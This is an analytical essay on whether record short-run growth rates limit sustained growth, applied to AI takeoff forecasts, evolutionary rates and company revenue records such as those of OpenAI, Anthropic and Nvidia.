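# Do Peak Short-Run Growth Rates Limit Sustained Growth in Technological Takeoffs?

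## What the question means and why forecasters ask it

A technological takeoff is a period in which a technology grows much faster than before. Forecasters want to know how fast a takeoff could go, for instance one in which robots build most of the next robots, but they have no completed example to measure. So they look for the fastest growth seen elsewhere, such as a company with record revenue, an industry that multiplied its output in wartime, or an organism that breeds very quickly. These records usually come from short bursts. A takeoff that transforms an economy has to last much longer, and it is unclear what forecasters can infer about sustained growth from a burst.

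A fruit fly population can double in days under ideal conditions. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar apply this fact to machines in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note on how fast robots could multiply. They first call the flies "proof of concept that biological replicators with brains can double in days", which leaves open the possibility that machines might double even faster. A few lines later, they rule that out by taking days or weeks as "an upper bound" on how fast robot numbers could double. The difference matters because, when they project how manufacturing gets cheaper with experience, their middle estimate has robots eventually doubling every few hours, which is faster than the upper bound allows.

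### Three claims about a record

The cap claim is that no future sustained growth rate will exceed the fastest burst seen so far. Applied to the flies, it means that no industrial system will ever keep doubling faster than the fastest-breeding animal with a brain. A single process that sustains growth above the old record would refute the claim.

The predictor claim is that a faster burst of growth predicts a higher sustained rate later. The claim is about likelihood, so a fair test needs many cases, including bursts that fizzled. It matters for forecasts of robot production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, and production of robotic arms about every eight years. Someone who holds the predictor claim would expect humanoid production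 to keep growing faster than arm production. Denain and Rivière are wary of reading the trend that way, since humanoid output started from a tiny base and most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing.

Under the possibility claim, a burst of growth proves that a rate is attainable, so growth could continue at that rate if its limits went away. One case can establish that the rate is attainable. Showing that growth could continue requires explaining what caused the burst to end and why the same thing would not end the next one. The old case also has to resemble the new one in whatever made the growth possible, and people disagree about whether it does.

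The researcher Carl Shulman states the possibility claim most plainly in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin. Cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, so he argues it is "physically possible" for machinery and computers to double on a very short time scale. Wiblin objects that bigger and more complicated organisms double more slowly, with humans managing perhaps 4 percent growth a year at best, and that an industrial economy is very complicated. Shulman grants the trend but attributes much of it to food. Wild animals spend their energy finding their next meal, whereas chickens that farmers breed for size and feed without limit grow far larger than a wild adult within six weeks. He adds that each human child must learn everything afresh, while a trained AI system can be copied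 whole. The point about copying seems stronger than the one about food, because a chicken putting on weight is one animal growing rather than a population doubling.

The cap claim implies that the highest attainable growth rate is at most the record, while the possibility claim implies that it is at least the record. Both can be true only if the record is exactly the highest attainable rate.

### Measuring the burst and what came after

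The growth rate here is the continuous, or logarithmic, rate, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a quantity's end value to its start value, divided by the number of years between them. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 100 percent a year in ordinary terms, but its continuous growth rate is 0.69 per year. Growth of 30 percent a year is a continuous rate of 0.26 per year, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

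Suppose a new factory makes 100 machines a month. Output grows fastest in the first three months, when it doubles to 200 a month, and it reaches 800 a month after three years. The peak short-run rate is the highest growth rate over a short window. Here that window is three months, and the rate is ln(2) ÷ 0.25, or 2.77 per year. The sustained rate is the average growth rate over a window several times longer than the peak window. Over the full three years it is ln(8) ÷ 3, or 0.69 per year. The sustained-to-peak ratio is the sustained rate divided by the peak short-run rate of the same quantity, which is 0.25 in this example. A manager who projected the first quarter's growth rate over all three years would have expected twelve doublings instead of three, and about 410,000 machines a month instead of 800.

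Any comparison between a burst and later growth has to give the lengths of both time windows. A ratio of 0.25, for example, means little to a reader who does not know that the windows were three months and three years.

It also has to make clear what kind of quantity is growing. The factory's monthly figure is an output. The number of its machines in use worldwide is a stock, and if 10,000 were already running when the boom began, the quarter that doubled output added only about 4 percent to the stock. Among forecasts of robot growth, Forethought counts robots in existence, whose most recent doubling took six years, while Denain and Rivière count robots made per year. Other cases concern prices. When the price of a calculation halves, a dollar buys twice as many calculations, whether or not anyone buys more. Still other cases concern performance measures, which depend on a chosen scale. One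 such measure in AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Going from one hour to two and going from ten hours to twenty both count as doublings, but the two steps may not be equally hard.

### Takeoff, and the cases forecasters compare it with

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, set out two definitions of AI takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year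 period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition involves growth of 0.17 per year, several times the world economy's current rate.

People who expect a takeoff usually do so because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do all or nearly all the work of developing better AI systems. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and this loop might compress years of progress into months or weeks. Sarma and colleagues note that this could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders see much of it. They also describe people who expect shortages of hardware or data, or diminishing returns to research, to hold the loop back for a decade or more.

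Forecasters who want to estimate a growth rate can use a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable to the one being forecast. Shulman, like Davidson and Hadshar, uses living organisms, because organisms copy themselves. Epoch AI uses wartime industries for robots, arguing that a robot able to do most manual work would set off a similar rush of demand. Denain and Rivière write that the wartime cases suggest such growth is physically achievable but don't show whether faster growth is. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder instead calculates a maximum growth rate from existing production methods, without relying on past records.

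### Why the speed matters

Shulman cares about the question because the answer affects how much time people would have to act. He argues that if AI systems went from a small share of economic and scientific activity to nearly all of it in twenty years rather than two, it would make a "huge difference for our ability to respond". For example, a government that wants the option of regulating powerful AI may first need to know where the advanced chips are. That takes tracking systems, treaties and enforcement, which have to be started years ahead. If AI software is already doubling in capability every month instead of every year, it will be too late to start. Shulman compares an economy growing at full speed to an Industrial Revolution that fits inside one electoral term, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office.

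The same worry applies to relations between states. Robots that double twelve times in a year multiply 4,096-fold, so a country one year behind might never catch up, particularly if the leader has used the year to claim unowned resources. The worry also applies to forecasting. Sarma and colleagues warn that watching the evidence and adjusting step by step may be unrealistic if there is little time to gather evidence.

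Confusing the cap claim with the possibility claim does practical harm. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, which means ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one a month. If the cap claim were true, a planner could use the fastest burst on record to calculate the minimum time an expansion could take. The possibility claim gives no such minimum, so a planner who mistakes a proof of possibility for a cap may overestimate the time available.

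### Who holds the cap claim

Explicit statements of the cap claim are hard to find in writing about AI and growth, and the clearest comes from an opponent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output could come to grow by more than 30 percent a year. One objection he lists is that even China in its boom never sustained more than 10 percent: "So 30% is out of the question." He replies that this reasoning would have failed repeatedly in the past. World growth of 0.3 percent around 1400 was above the range people had seen before, and so was 3 percent around 1900. Later he uses the Chinese record to argue the opposite, since large economies have already managed 10 percent and 30 percent would be only three times as fast.

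Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed that work, comes closest to holding this view. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he calls growth of 30 percent "way outside any historical precedent". He distrusts the argument that growth once rose tenfold and so might do it again, because the multiple depends on how slow ancient growth was. If the starting rate was 0.03 percent instead of 0.3, the past increase becomes a hundredfold, and the same logic would make 300 percent thinkable. He thinks history solidly shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Yet Jones concludes only that 30 percent is very unlikely, and he allows that he may be wrong. He also relies heavily on mechanisms: tasks that machines cannot speed up, the cost of replacing equipment, and resistance from owners and workers who don't want to lose what they have. His view is therefore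 a reasoned forecast, which is a much weaker claim than a cap on growth.

Davidson conceded that the multiple is sensitive to the starting point, but asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600, one of whom wrongly dismisses 3 percent growth because history has shown a rise of only about 0.3 points. The example works well against anyone who rules out a growth rate just because it is unprecedented. It is less decisive about short bursts, because Davidson's historical figures describe the general pace of growth, and an economy recovering from war or famine might have grown quickly for a year or two without this showing in the figures. Someone could accept his whole reply and still hold that modern growth has never exceeded the fastest short bursts of earlier centuries.

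More often, writers cite the record in place of an explicit argument. Ramani and Wang, listing reasons to doubt explosive growth, note that output per person in the leading economy has never grown by more than 3 percent a year on trend. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) compares the company's projections with the fastest-growing firms on record and concludes "probably not", which is a judgement of likelihood. Some writers cite a record only for scale. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, for example, compares a simulated 12 percent growth rate to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

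Energy researchers come closer to actually using a cap. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (2015) examines 32 metals between 1972 and 2012 and finds that the fastest average growth over any 18-year period was 14.7 percent a year, against a median of 2.3 percent. It then estimates how much solar power the world could install in 2030 if no metal's production grew faster than that maximum. For one type of thin-film panel, the supply of indium would limit installation to 340 gigawatts a year. This limit on growth is a working assumption, and it is stricter than the cap claim because growth in the best single year must be at least as high as the 18-year average, and is probably higher.

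Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, find that countries that adopted wind and solar power late have not reached higher maximum growth rates than the pioneers, even though they generally moved through the stages of adoption more quickly. Most arguments that rely on a record growth rate lack this kind of evidence that later attempts have failed to beat it. They conclude only that matching or exceeding the fastest national growth worldwide "may be challenging". Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, find long periods of fairly steady growth with pulses in between. They use the experience of early adopters to estimate probabilities for future growth rather than a single ceiling.

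## What the arithmetic of growth rates guarantees

One narrow version of the claim that peak short-run growth rates cap sustained growth is a theorem. The average growth rate over a period cannot exceed the highest rate within that period.

To prove this, divide the period into n windows of equal length, and let X₀, X₁, … Xₙ be the size of the quantity at the start and at the end of each window. The logarithmic growth in window i is rᵢ = ln(Xᵢ/Xᵢ₋₁). Adding these up cancels every intermediate value:

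r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = ln(Xₙ/X₀)

Dividing both sides by n shows that average growth over the whole period is the ordinary average of the window rates. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so within one period the sustained-to-peak ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the growth rate was the same in every window.

The guarantee requires the period to be a whole number of windows long. Suppose a company doubles its sales overnight, and does so again eighteen months later. Its growth rate over those eighteen months is 0.92 per year, but no twelve-month window contains both jumps, so its best twelve-month rate is only 0.69. The possible excess over the best window's rate shrinks as the period gets longer, and is at most a tenth of that rate once the period is ten times as long as the window.

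The proof applies only when the average and the maximum come from the same list of windows. A forecaster who compares next decade's average growth with last decade's peak is using two different lists, and the average of one can exceed the maximum of the other. To conclude that past peaks cap future growth, she also needs a premise about the economy, backed by economic evidence, that whatever produced the past rates will keep producing similar ones. Jones's reasons for doubting 30 percent growth come close to supplying such a premise.

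### How luck inflates a peak

Suppose a company's sales grow by an average of 5 percent per quarter, in logarithmic terms, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each quarter's growth is drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

Over ten years the company has forty quarters. The largest of forty independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. Expected growth in the best quarter is therefore 5 + 2.16 × 10, or about 27 percent, more than five times the company's true average.

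The same company's annual growth has a mean of 20 percent, the sum of four quarters. Its standard deviation only doubles, to 20 points, because good and bad luck partly cancel over the year. The largest of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best year is near 51 percent, about two and a half times the mean. Sales would double in about eight months at the pace of the company's best quarter, and in sixteen months at the pace of its best year. At its sustained rate, sales double every three and a half years.

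The peak rises further when the search covers more companies. Twenty-five identical companies produce 1,000 quarters of data in a decade, and the expected growth in the best quarter is about 37 percent, even though the company that achieves it is no better than the others. Similarly, the fastest growth ever seen across all firms or industries with data partly reflects how many cases were searched.

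In this example, the premise that conditions stay the same gives the cap claim little support for single quarters but strong support for sustained growth. By symmetry, the best of the next forty quarters has an even chance of beating the best of the last forty. But the average of forty quarters has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so a decade that averaged 27 percent a quarter would lie almost fourteen standard deviations above the mean. The cap claim is therefore almost certain to hold over a decade if conditions stay the same, but the old record sets no limit if a new product raises the company's true average to 30 percent a quarter.

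In this example, the forecaster should expect 5 percent growth right after the best quarter, the same as in any other quarter. Growth will probably drop by more than 20 points, and an observer may look for a cause, such as a saturated market or a careless manager, when there isn't one. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, which doesn't carry over. If growth were partly persistent, with a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive quarters, the expected rate after a 27 percent quarter would be about 16 percent.

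The predictor claim holds only if companies' true average growth rates differ. Suppose their true quarterly averages vary around 5 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, while luck in each quarter still has a standard deviation of 10. Variances add, so a single quarter's growth has a variance of 4 from real differences and 100 from luck, and only about 4 percent of any surprise reflects the company itself. After seeing one randomly chosen quarter of 27 percent growth, a forecaster should raise her estimate of that company's average from 5 percent to 5.8. A ten-year record is much more informative, because averaging forty quarters cuts the variance from luck to 2.5, and about 62 percent of the surprise then reflects the company. The predictor claim can therefore be true and still be nearly useless for short bursts. How far it holds for real companies depends on how persistent their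 growth is, which only data on firms can settle.

### Why measured rates fall as the window lengthens

Evolutionary biologists have argued about window length for forty years, because they compare rates of change over spans from one summer to many millions of years. Their classic unit, the darwin, is a change in size by a factor of e per million years, so it is a continuous growth rate in the same sense as a company's. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich pointed out in 1983 that the fastest rates come from the shortest intervals. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, describe the same pattern in DNA sequences, body traits and the formation of new species. They doubt that evolution is simply speeding up towards the present, because short intervals deep in the fossil record also give high rates.

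How steeply the rate falls as the window lengthens depends on how change accumulates. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) compares three cases by how far a trait moves in a time T, regardless of direction. In a steady trend, the distance is proportional to T, so the rate is the same for every window. In a random walk, where each step is equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance grows with the square root of T, so the rate falls as 1/√T. If the trait only fluctuates around a fixed level, it is about as far from its starting point after one generation as after a thousand, so the rate falls as 1/T. The fossil rates Gingerich collected fall almost exactly as 1/T.

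Measurement error alone would produce that last pattern, as O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue. Let x₁ and x₂ be the true logarithms of a size at the start and end of a window, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors in measuring them. Then

measured rate = (x₂ − x₁)/T + (ε₂ − ε₁)/T

With steady growth, the first term is the same for every window. The errors in the second term don't increase with the window's length, T, because the accuracy of a measurement doesn't depend on the time between measurements. Since these fixed errors are divided by T, the second term falls as 1/T and dominates when T is small.

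The same thing happens to sales figures. If a company's sales grow 20 percent a year, but the first figure is 3 percent too low and the last is 3 percent too high, the two errors add about 0.6 points to the measured annual growth rate over ten years, 6 points over one year, and 72 points over one month. Measured over that month, the company seems to be growing at 92 percent a year.

O'Meara and Beaulieu tested the idea by randomly shuffling 5,886 measured changes in body size among the time intervals, so that a few years' change might be divided by millions of years. A curve fitted to the shuffled data explained, on average, 85.6 percent of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9 percent for a curve fitted to the real data. The case that is hardest to explain biologically comes from *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025), which examined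 changes in animals, mostly harvested fish, over less than one generation. Evolution between generations could not have occurred in that time, yet the rates fell with the interval in much the same way. The paper's headline statistic is weaker, because variation in time intervals explains 99.5 percent of the differences between six data sets in how rate and time vary together, but only 39 percent without the body-size data.

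Shuffling shows that the amount of change has little to do with the time elapsed, but the short-run changes could still be real, because a trait that moves fast but can't move far would give the same result. Gingerich holds roughly this view. He thinks the bursts are real, but limits on body size keep them from adding up. Mammals range from a shrew of about 3 grams to a whale of about 100 tonnes, a gap he puts at about 1,000 steps of a tenth of a standard deviation each. At one random step per generation, mammals starting from a middling size would fill the whole range in about 65,000 generations, and they have had around ten million. Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution*, finds that over the longest spans rates fall less steeply, approaching the 1/√T of a random walk. De Lisle and Svensson tested Hansen's scheme on the body-size data and found no strong support for it.

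In a breeding experiment with mice, measuring growth over a longer window reduced the noise but left the trend almost unchanged. The geneticist Douglas Falconer kept six lines of mice for 23 generations, selecting for larger body size each time, and Gingerich calculated the growth rates. From one generation to the next, the mice grew by 0.111 standard deviations on average, with a spread of 0.385 around that average. Measured over two generations, the average rate was 0.110 per generation, but the spread fell to 0.212. If luck had been independent from one generation to the next, as in the sales example, doubling the window would have reduced the spread only to about 0.27. The actual drop was nearer to the halving that fixed errors would cause. Most of the swings were therefore probably temporary. An unusually heavy generation makes growth look fast when it arrives and slow when the next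 generation returns toward the trend.

A low sustained-to-peak ratio is therefore weak evidence that a real limit stopped a burst of growth, because luck or an inaccurate first figure would also produce one. O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend comparing windows of equal length, as researchers do when they estimate tree growth from cores with similar numbers of annual rings. So forecasters should not compare one industry's best quarter with another's best decade. It also helps to look at total growth over each window before dividing by time, as De Lisle and Svensson advise for evolution.

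Measured rates can also rise as the measurement window lengthens, but only if change accelerates. De Lisle and Svensson mention runaway sexual selection as a possible example, and suspect that such processes are short-lived. A technological takeoff would accelerate while it lasted. Suppose output grows by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in four successive years. The four-year average is 25 percent, below the peak of 40, as the theorem requires. But at the end of the second year, the highest rate observed so far is 20 percent, and growth over the next two years will average 35 percent.

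### Growth in a fluctuating environment

So far luck has added to or subtracted from logarithmic growth. People usually quote growth in ordinary percentages, and averaging those gives an answer that is too high. In 1969 Lewontin and Cohen set out the standard model of the problem for biological populations. Each year the population is multiplied by a random factor A, so after t years it is

N(t) = A(t−1) × A(t−2) × … × A(0) × N(0)

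Taking logarithms turns the product of growth factors into a sum. Over a long time, the growth rate of almost every such population settles at the average of ln A, where A is the growth factor for one period. The logarithm of the average factor is higher than this unless A never varies, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. For example, a 30 percent loss lowers the logarithm by more than a 30 percent gain raises it.

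*Stochastic multiplicative population growth predicts and interprets Taylor’s power law* (Cohen, Xu and Schuster, 2013) gives an example in which a population is multiplied each year by either 0.7 or 1.2, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.95, a loss of 5 percent a year. The average of the logarithms is −0.087, so a typical population loses more than 8 percent a year, even though it grows by 20 percent in every good year.

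If the good year is slightly better, one average implies growth and the other implies decline. With factors of 0.7 and 1.4, the average factor is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 percent a year. But a bad year and a good year together multiply the population by 0.98, so it shrinks by about 1 percent a year. After a century, the average size across a very large number of such populations would be more than 130 times the starting size, while the median would be 36 percent of it. A few populations with long runs of good years account for the high average, and they are also the most likely to appear in a list of growth records.

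For moderate swings, the gap between the two averages is roughly half the variance of the growth factor, divided by the square of its mean. If the imaginary company's 5 percent average and 10-point standard deviation had been ordinary percentages, its logarithmic rate would have been about 4.4 percent a quarter. Compounding 5 percent for forty quarters gives sevenfold growth, but the typical outcome would be a little under sixfold. This correction is modest compared with the gap between a best quarter and an average one, but it becomes large when growth alternates between booms and crashes.

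The model assumes that the yearly factors are independent, that they always follow the same distribution, and that crowding never slows growth. Cohen and colleagues checked the first two assumptions against six forest plots in New York State, where foresters counted the trees fifteen times between 1931 and 2009. With one exception, their tests gave no reason to reject these assumptions. But the number of trees in those plots fell from 551 to 221, so the data are weak evidence about what happens when a population grows towards a limit.

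### When a total outgrows its own record

The arguments so far give reasons to expect sustained growth below the peak, but adding up the parts of an economy can have the opposite effect. Suppose one sector starts at 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year. Total output then grows as follows, in ordinary percentages.

| Year | Fast sector | Everything else | Total | Growth of total over the past year |
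|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 102.0 | 104.0 | 4% |
| 3 | 8 | 108.2 | 116.2 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 114.8 | 146.8 | 15% |
| 7 | 128 | 121.8 | 249.8 | 37% |
| 9 | 512 | 129.2 | 641.2 | 68% |

The total's growth rate rises from 4 to 37 percent in seven years, although neither part's growth rate rises. The total's rate is an average of the parts' rates, weighted by their shares of output, and the fast sector's share keeps rising. If every part grows at a constant continuous rate, the total's rate climbs each year by roughly the weighted variance of the parts' rates. It climbs slowly while the fast sector is tiny, fastest when the two parts are about the same size, and slowly again once the fast sector makes up nearly all output.

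The total's growth rate is a weighted average of its parts' growth rates, so it can't exceed that of the fastest-growing part. It can still exceed every rate the total has reached before, and in this example it does so every year. A century of data showing the total growing at 3 or 4 percent a year would be good evidence for a cap, but growth would exceed that cap within three years. Foreseeing this would require data on the fast-growing sector. An industrial revolution that began in a few small trades would look much like this in national accounts. So would robot production if humanoid output kept doubling every six months alongside a much larger, slower-growing output of robotic arms.

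The example assumes that a unit of the fast sector's output keeps its value. If the price halves each time output doubles, the sector's share of spending stays at 1 percent, and growth measured with up-to-date prices stays near 4 percent, however many units the sector produces. The example also assumes that the sector can keep up its pace as it gets bigger. While it is 1 percent of the economy, it can draw workers and materials from the other 99 percent with little effect on it. By the seventh year the sector is more than half of the economy, and it can't double again by drawing on the rest.

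## Firms: record revenue growth and how long it lasts

Companies make good test cases for claims about bursts of growth because many publish their sales every quarter and some have grown very fast. Forecasters also use them to judge whether an AI company's projections are believable. One such judgement dates from October 2025, and enough has happened since to check it.

### The record in 2025

OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025. It projected that revenue would grow by a factor of 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028, reaching about $100 billion. Greg Burnham studied these projections for Epoch AI. He looked for US companies from the past fifty years that had grown as fast from a similar size, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers.

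He found four companies whose revenue grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. OpenAI was about to join them, and only Moderna had clearly been faster. Seven companies had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in a decade or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. During that phase, their revenue multiplied by a median of 1.3 each year. OpenAI was proposing to achieve the same increase in three years.

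Burnham had no complete database of company revenues, so he asked three AI models for candidates, spot-checked their answers and invited readers to send him faster cases. This search may have missed the true record, and widening it to other countries turned up ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which made the same climb in five years. The median includes only companies that reached $100 billion, so the typical company with $10 billion in sales probably grows more slowly than 1.3 times a year.

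Nvidia took eight years, but almost all of its growth came in two years near the end, when revenue started at about $28 billion and slightly more than doubled each year. Burnham found only two other companies whose revenue had more than doubled in a single year from above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 with a new drug for hepatitis C, and Cheniere went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices soared.

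Those bursts did not last. Gilead's accounts show revenue rising for one more year, to $32.6 billion in 2015, and then falling to $22.1 billion by 2018. Cheniere's revenue had fallen back to about $16 billion by 2024. Moderna's rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, then fell to $3.2 billion by 2024.

### Testing the record against 2026

OpenAI will probably beat its 2026 revenue projection of $30 billion. News about AI companies usually gives a run rate, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put OpenAI's August run rate at roughly double its level at the end of 2025. By the end of September it was about $50 billion. If the run rate rose smoothly between these dates and stays flat through December, OpenAI's 2026 revenue will be about $36 billion. Burnham had written that $50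 billion in 2028 would be "an impressive feat in its own right", and OpenAI reached that run rate two years early.

Growth then stopped, at least for a while. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below the company's expectations. If sales stay at this level, OpenAI will miss the $60 billion projected for 2027.

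Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models, has grown much faster than OpenAI projected for itself. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, about twelve times the 2024 figure (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). It then took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), including $787 million in the second quarter (Fortune 2026). By subtraction, revenue was about $370 million in the first quarter of 2025 and about $3.4 billion in the second half of that year.

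| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | Growth over previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.4 | |
| April–June 2025 | 0.8 | about 110% |
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.1 | about 50% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | about 130% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue was about $9 billion in the four quarters to March 2026 and about $35 billion in the four quarters to September. That total almost quadrupled in six months, from a size that Burnham's method treats as equivalent to $10 billion. Gilead, the fastest-growing company of that size in his study, grew 2.2 times in one year. A forecaster who had used his list as a cap on company growth would have been wrong within a year.

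Burnham only called it unlikely that OpenAI's revenue would reach $100 billion in 2028, and that forecast is still open. He also gave the strongest counterargument, that OpenAI's revenue was already tripling every year and could reach the target even if growth slowed somewhat.

No AI developer has yet earned $100 billion in revenue in a year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on October 31 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). If its revenue next year is a quarter more than that, Anthropic will have gone from less than $5 billion in annual revenue to $100 billion in two years. But the company warns in its filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

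Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that these companies use, has broken its own record. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103 percent from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Its first big doubling started from $28 billion a year, and this one started from an annual pace of $228 billion. Growth in the same quarter had been 206 percent in 2023, 94 percent in 2024 and 62 percent in 2025. That two-year decline was good reason to expect less than 62 percent in 2026.

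### What the revenue figures measure

A run rate exaggerates the size of a growing company because it extrapolates a full year from the latest and largest month. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12. Four times Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, well below its $81 billion run rate a month later. The run rate rose 14 percent in October alone. It would grow almost fivefold in a year at that pace, but one busy month is weak evidence that the pace will last.

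Accounting choices also affect reported revenue. News outlets widely reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained why it was really $50 billion. When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, and by that method the two companies had almost the same run rate at the end of September. The choice of method affects growth rates much less, as long as the proportion of sales made through partners stays about the same.

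Even ordinary quarterly growth rates can mislead, because quarters can differ in length. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, 12 percent more than in the quarter before, but *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) notes that the forecast covers an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent.

### How much of the peak lasted

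Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fitted growth curves to OpenAI's reported revenue run rates and found that growth slowed at the end of 2023. Revenue had been growing by a factor of 13.8 a year (90 percent interval 9.5 to 20), but from then until August 2025 it grew by a factor of 3.2 a year (3.0 to 3.4). The run rate was $2 billion when growth slowed. If it had kept growing as fast as in the first ten months of the data, it would have reached almost $130 billion by August 2025, instead of $13 billion.

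The sustained-to-peak ratio can be calculated for OpenAI and three of the other companies. Each longer window starts when the burst does and lasts 4 or 4.5 times as long. Rates are annual and continuously compounded.

| Company | Peak window | Peak rate | Longer window | Sustained rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 2020 to 2021 | 3.14 | 2020 to 2024 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Gilead | 2013 to 2014 | 0.80 | 2013 to 2017 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
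| OpenAI | March to December 2023 | 2.62 | March 2023 to November 2026 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| Nvidia | October quarter, 2022 to 2023 | 1.12 | October quarter, 2022 to 2026 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

A company that jumps once and then stays level for three years has a ratio of 0.25. Gilead's ratio is almost exactly that, because its later gains and losses nearly cancelled. Moderna's is far lower, because it lost most of what it had gained. OpenAI and Nvidia kept growing after their bursts, at a little over half and two thirds of their peak rates, respectively. These figures depend on the window chosen. Nvidia's fastest year ended in January 2024, when quarterly revenue was up 265 percent, and using that year as the peak lowers its ratio to 0.57.

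Anthropic is too young for a comparable figure. Its revenue grew at a continuous rate of 3.6 per year in its best quarter and at an average of 2.5 over the six quarters to September 2026, a ratio of 0.71, but this burst of growth may not be over.

Gilead and Nvidia have the two lowest peak rates in the table but very different ratios, and Moderna has the highest peak rate and the worst ratio. However, four famous companies are too few to test the predictor claim.

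### Size, age and persistence in large samples

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. If Gibrat's law were exactly true, a company with $10 billion in sales would be as likely to triple as one with $10 million, and OpenAI's size would be no reason to doubt its projections.

The law holds only roughly. In 1987, Bronwyn Hall found that it fitted larger publicly traded US manufacturers, while smaller ones tended to grow faster. Part of such a difference can be an illusion, because small firms that do badly often close and drop out of the data. Much of the rest seems to arise because so many small firms are young. In *Who Creates Jobs?* (2013), John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda used census records of nearly all private US employers and found that small firms had no systematic advantage in job growth over large firms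 of the same age. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is extremely young for a company of its size, so lists of past giants may be a poor guide to its growth.

Gibrat's law also fails for the spread of growth rates. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (Stanley, Amaral and colleagues, 1996) analysed all publicly traded US manufacturing firms between 1975 and 1991. The standard deviation of annual growth was proportional to sales raised to a power of about −0.15, so a firm with a hundred times the sales had about half the spread. If large firms were collections of independent small firms, the spread would fall to a tenth, so the parts of a large firm evidently grow and shrink together to a large extent.

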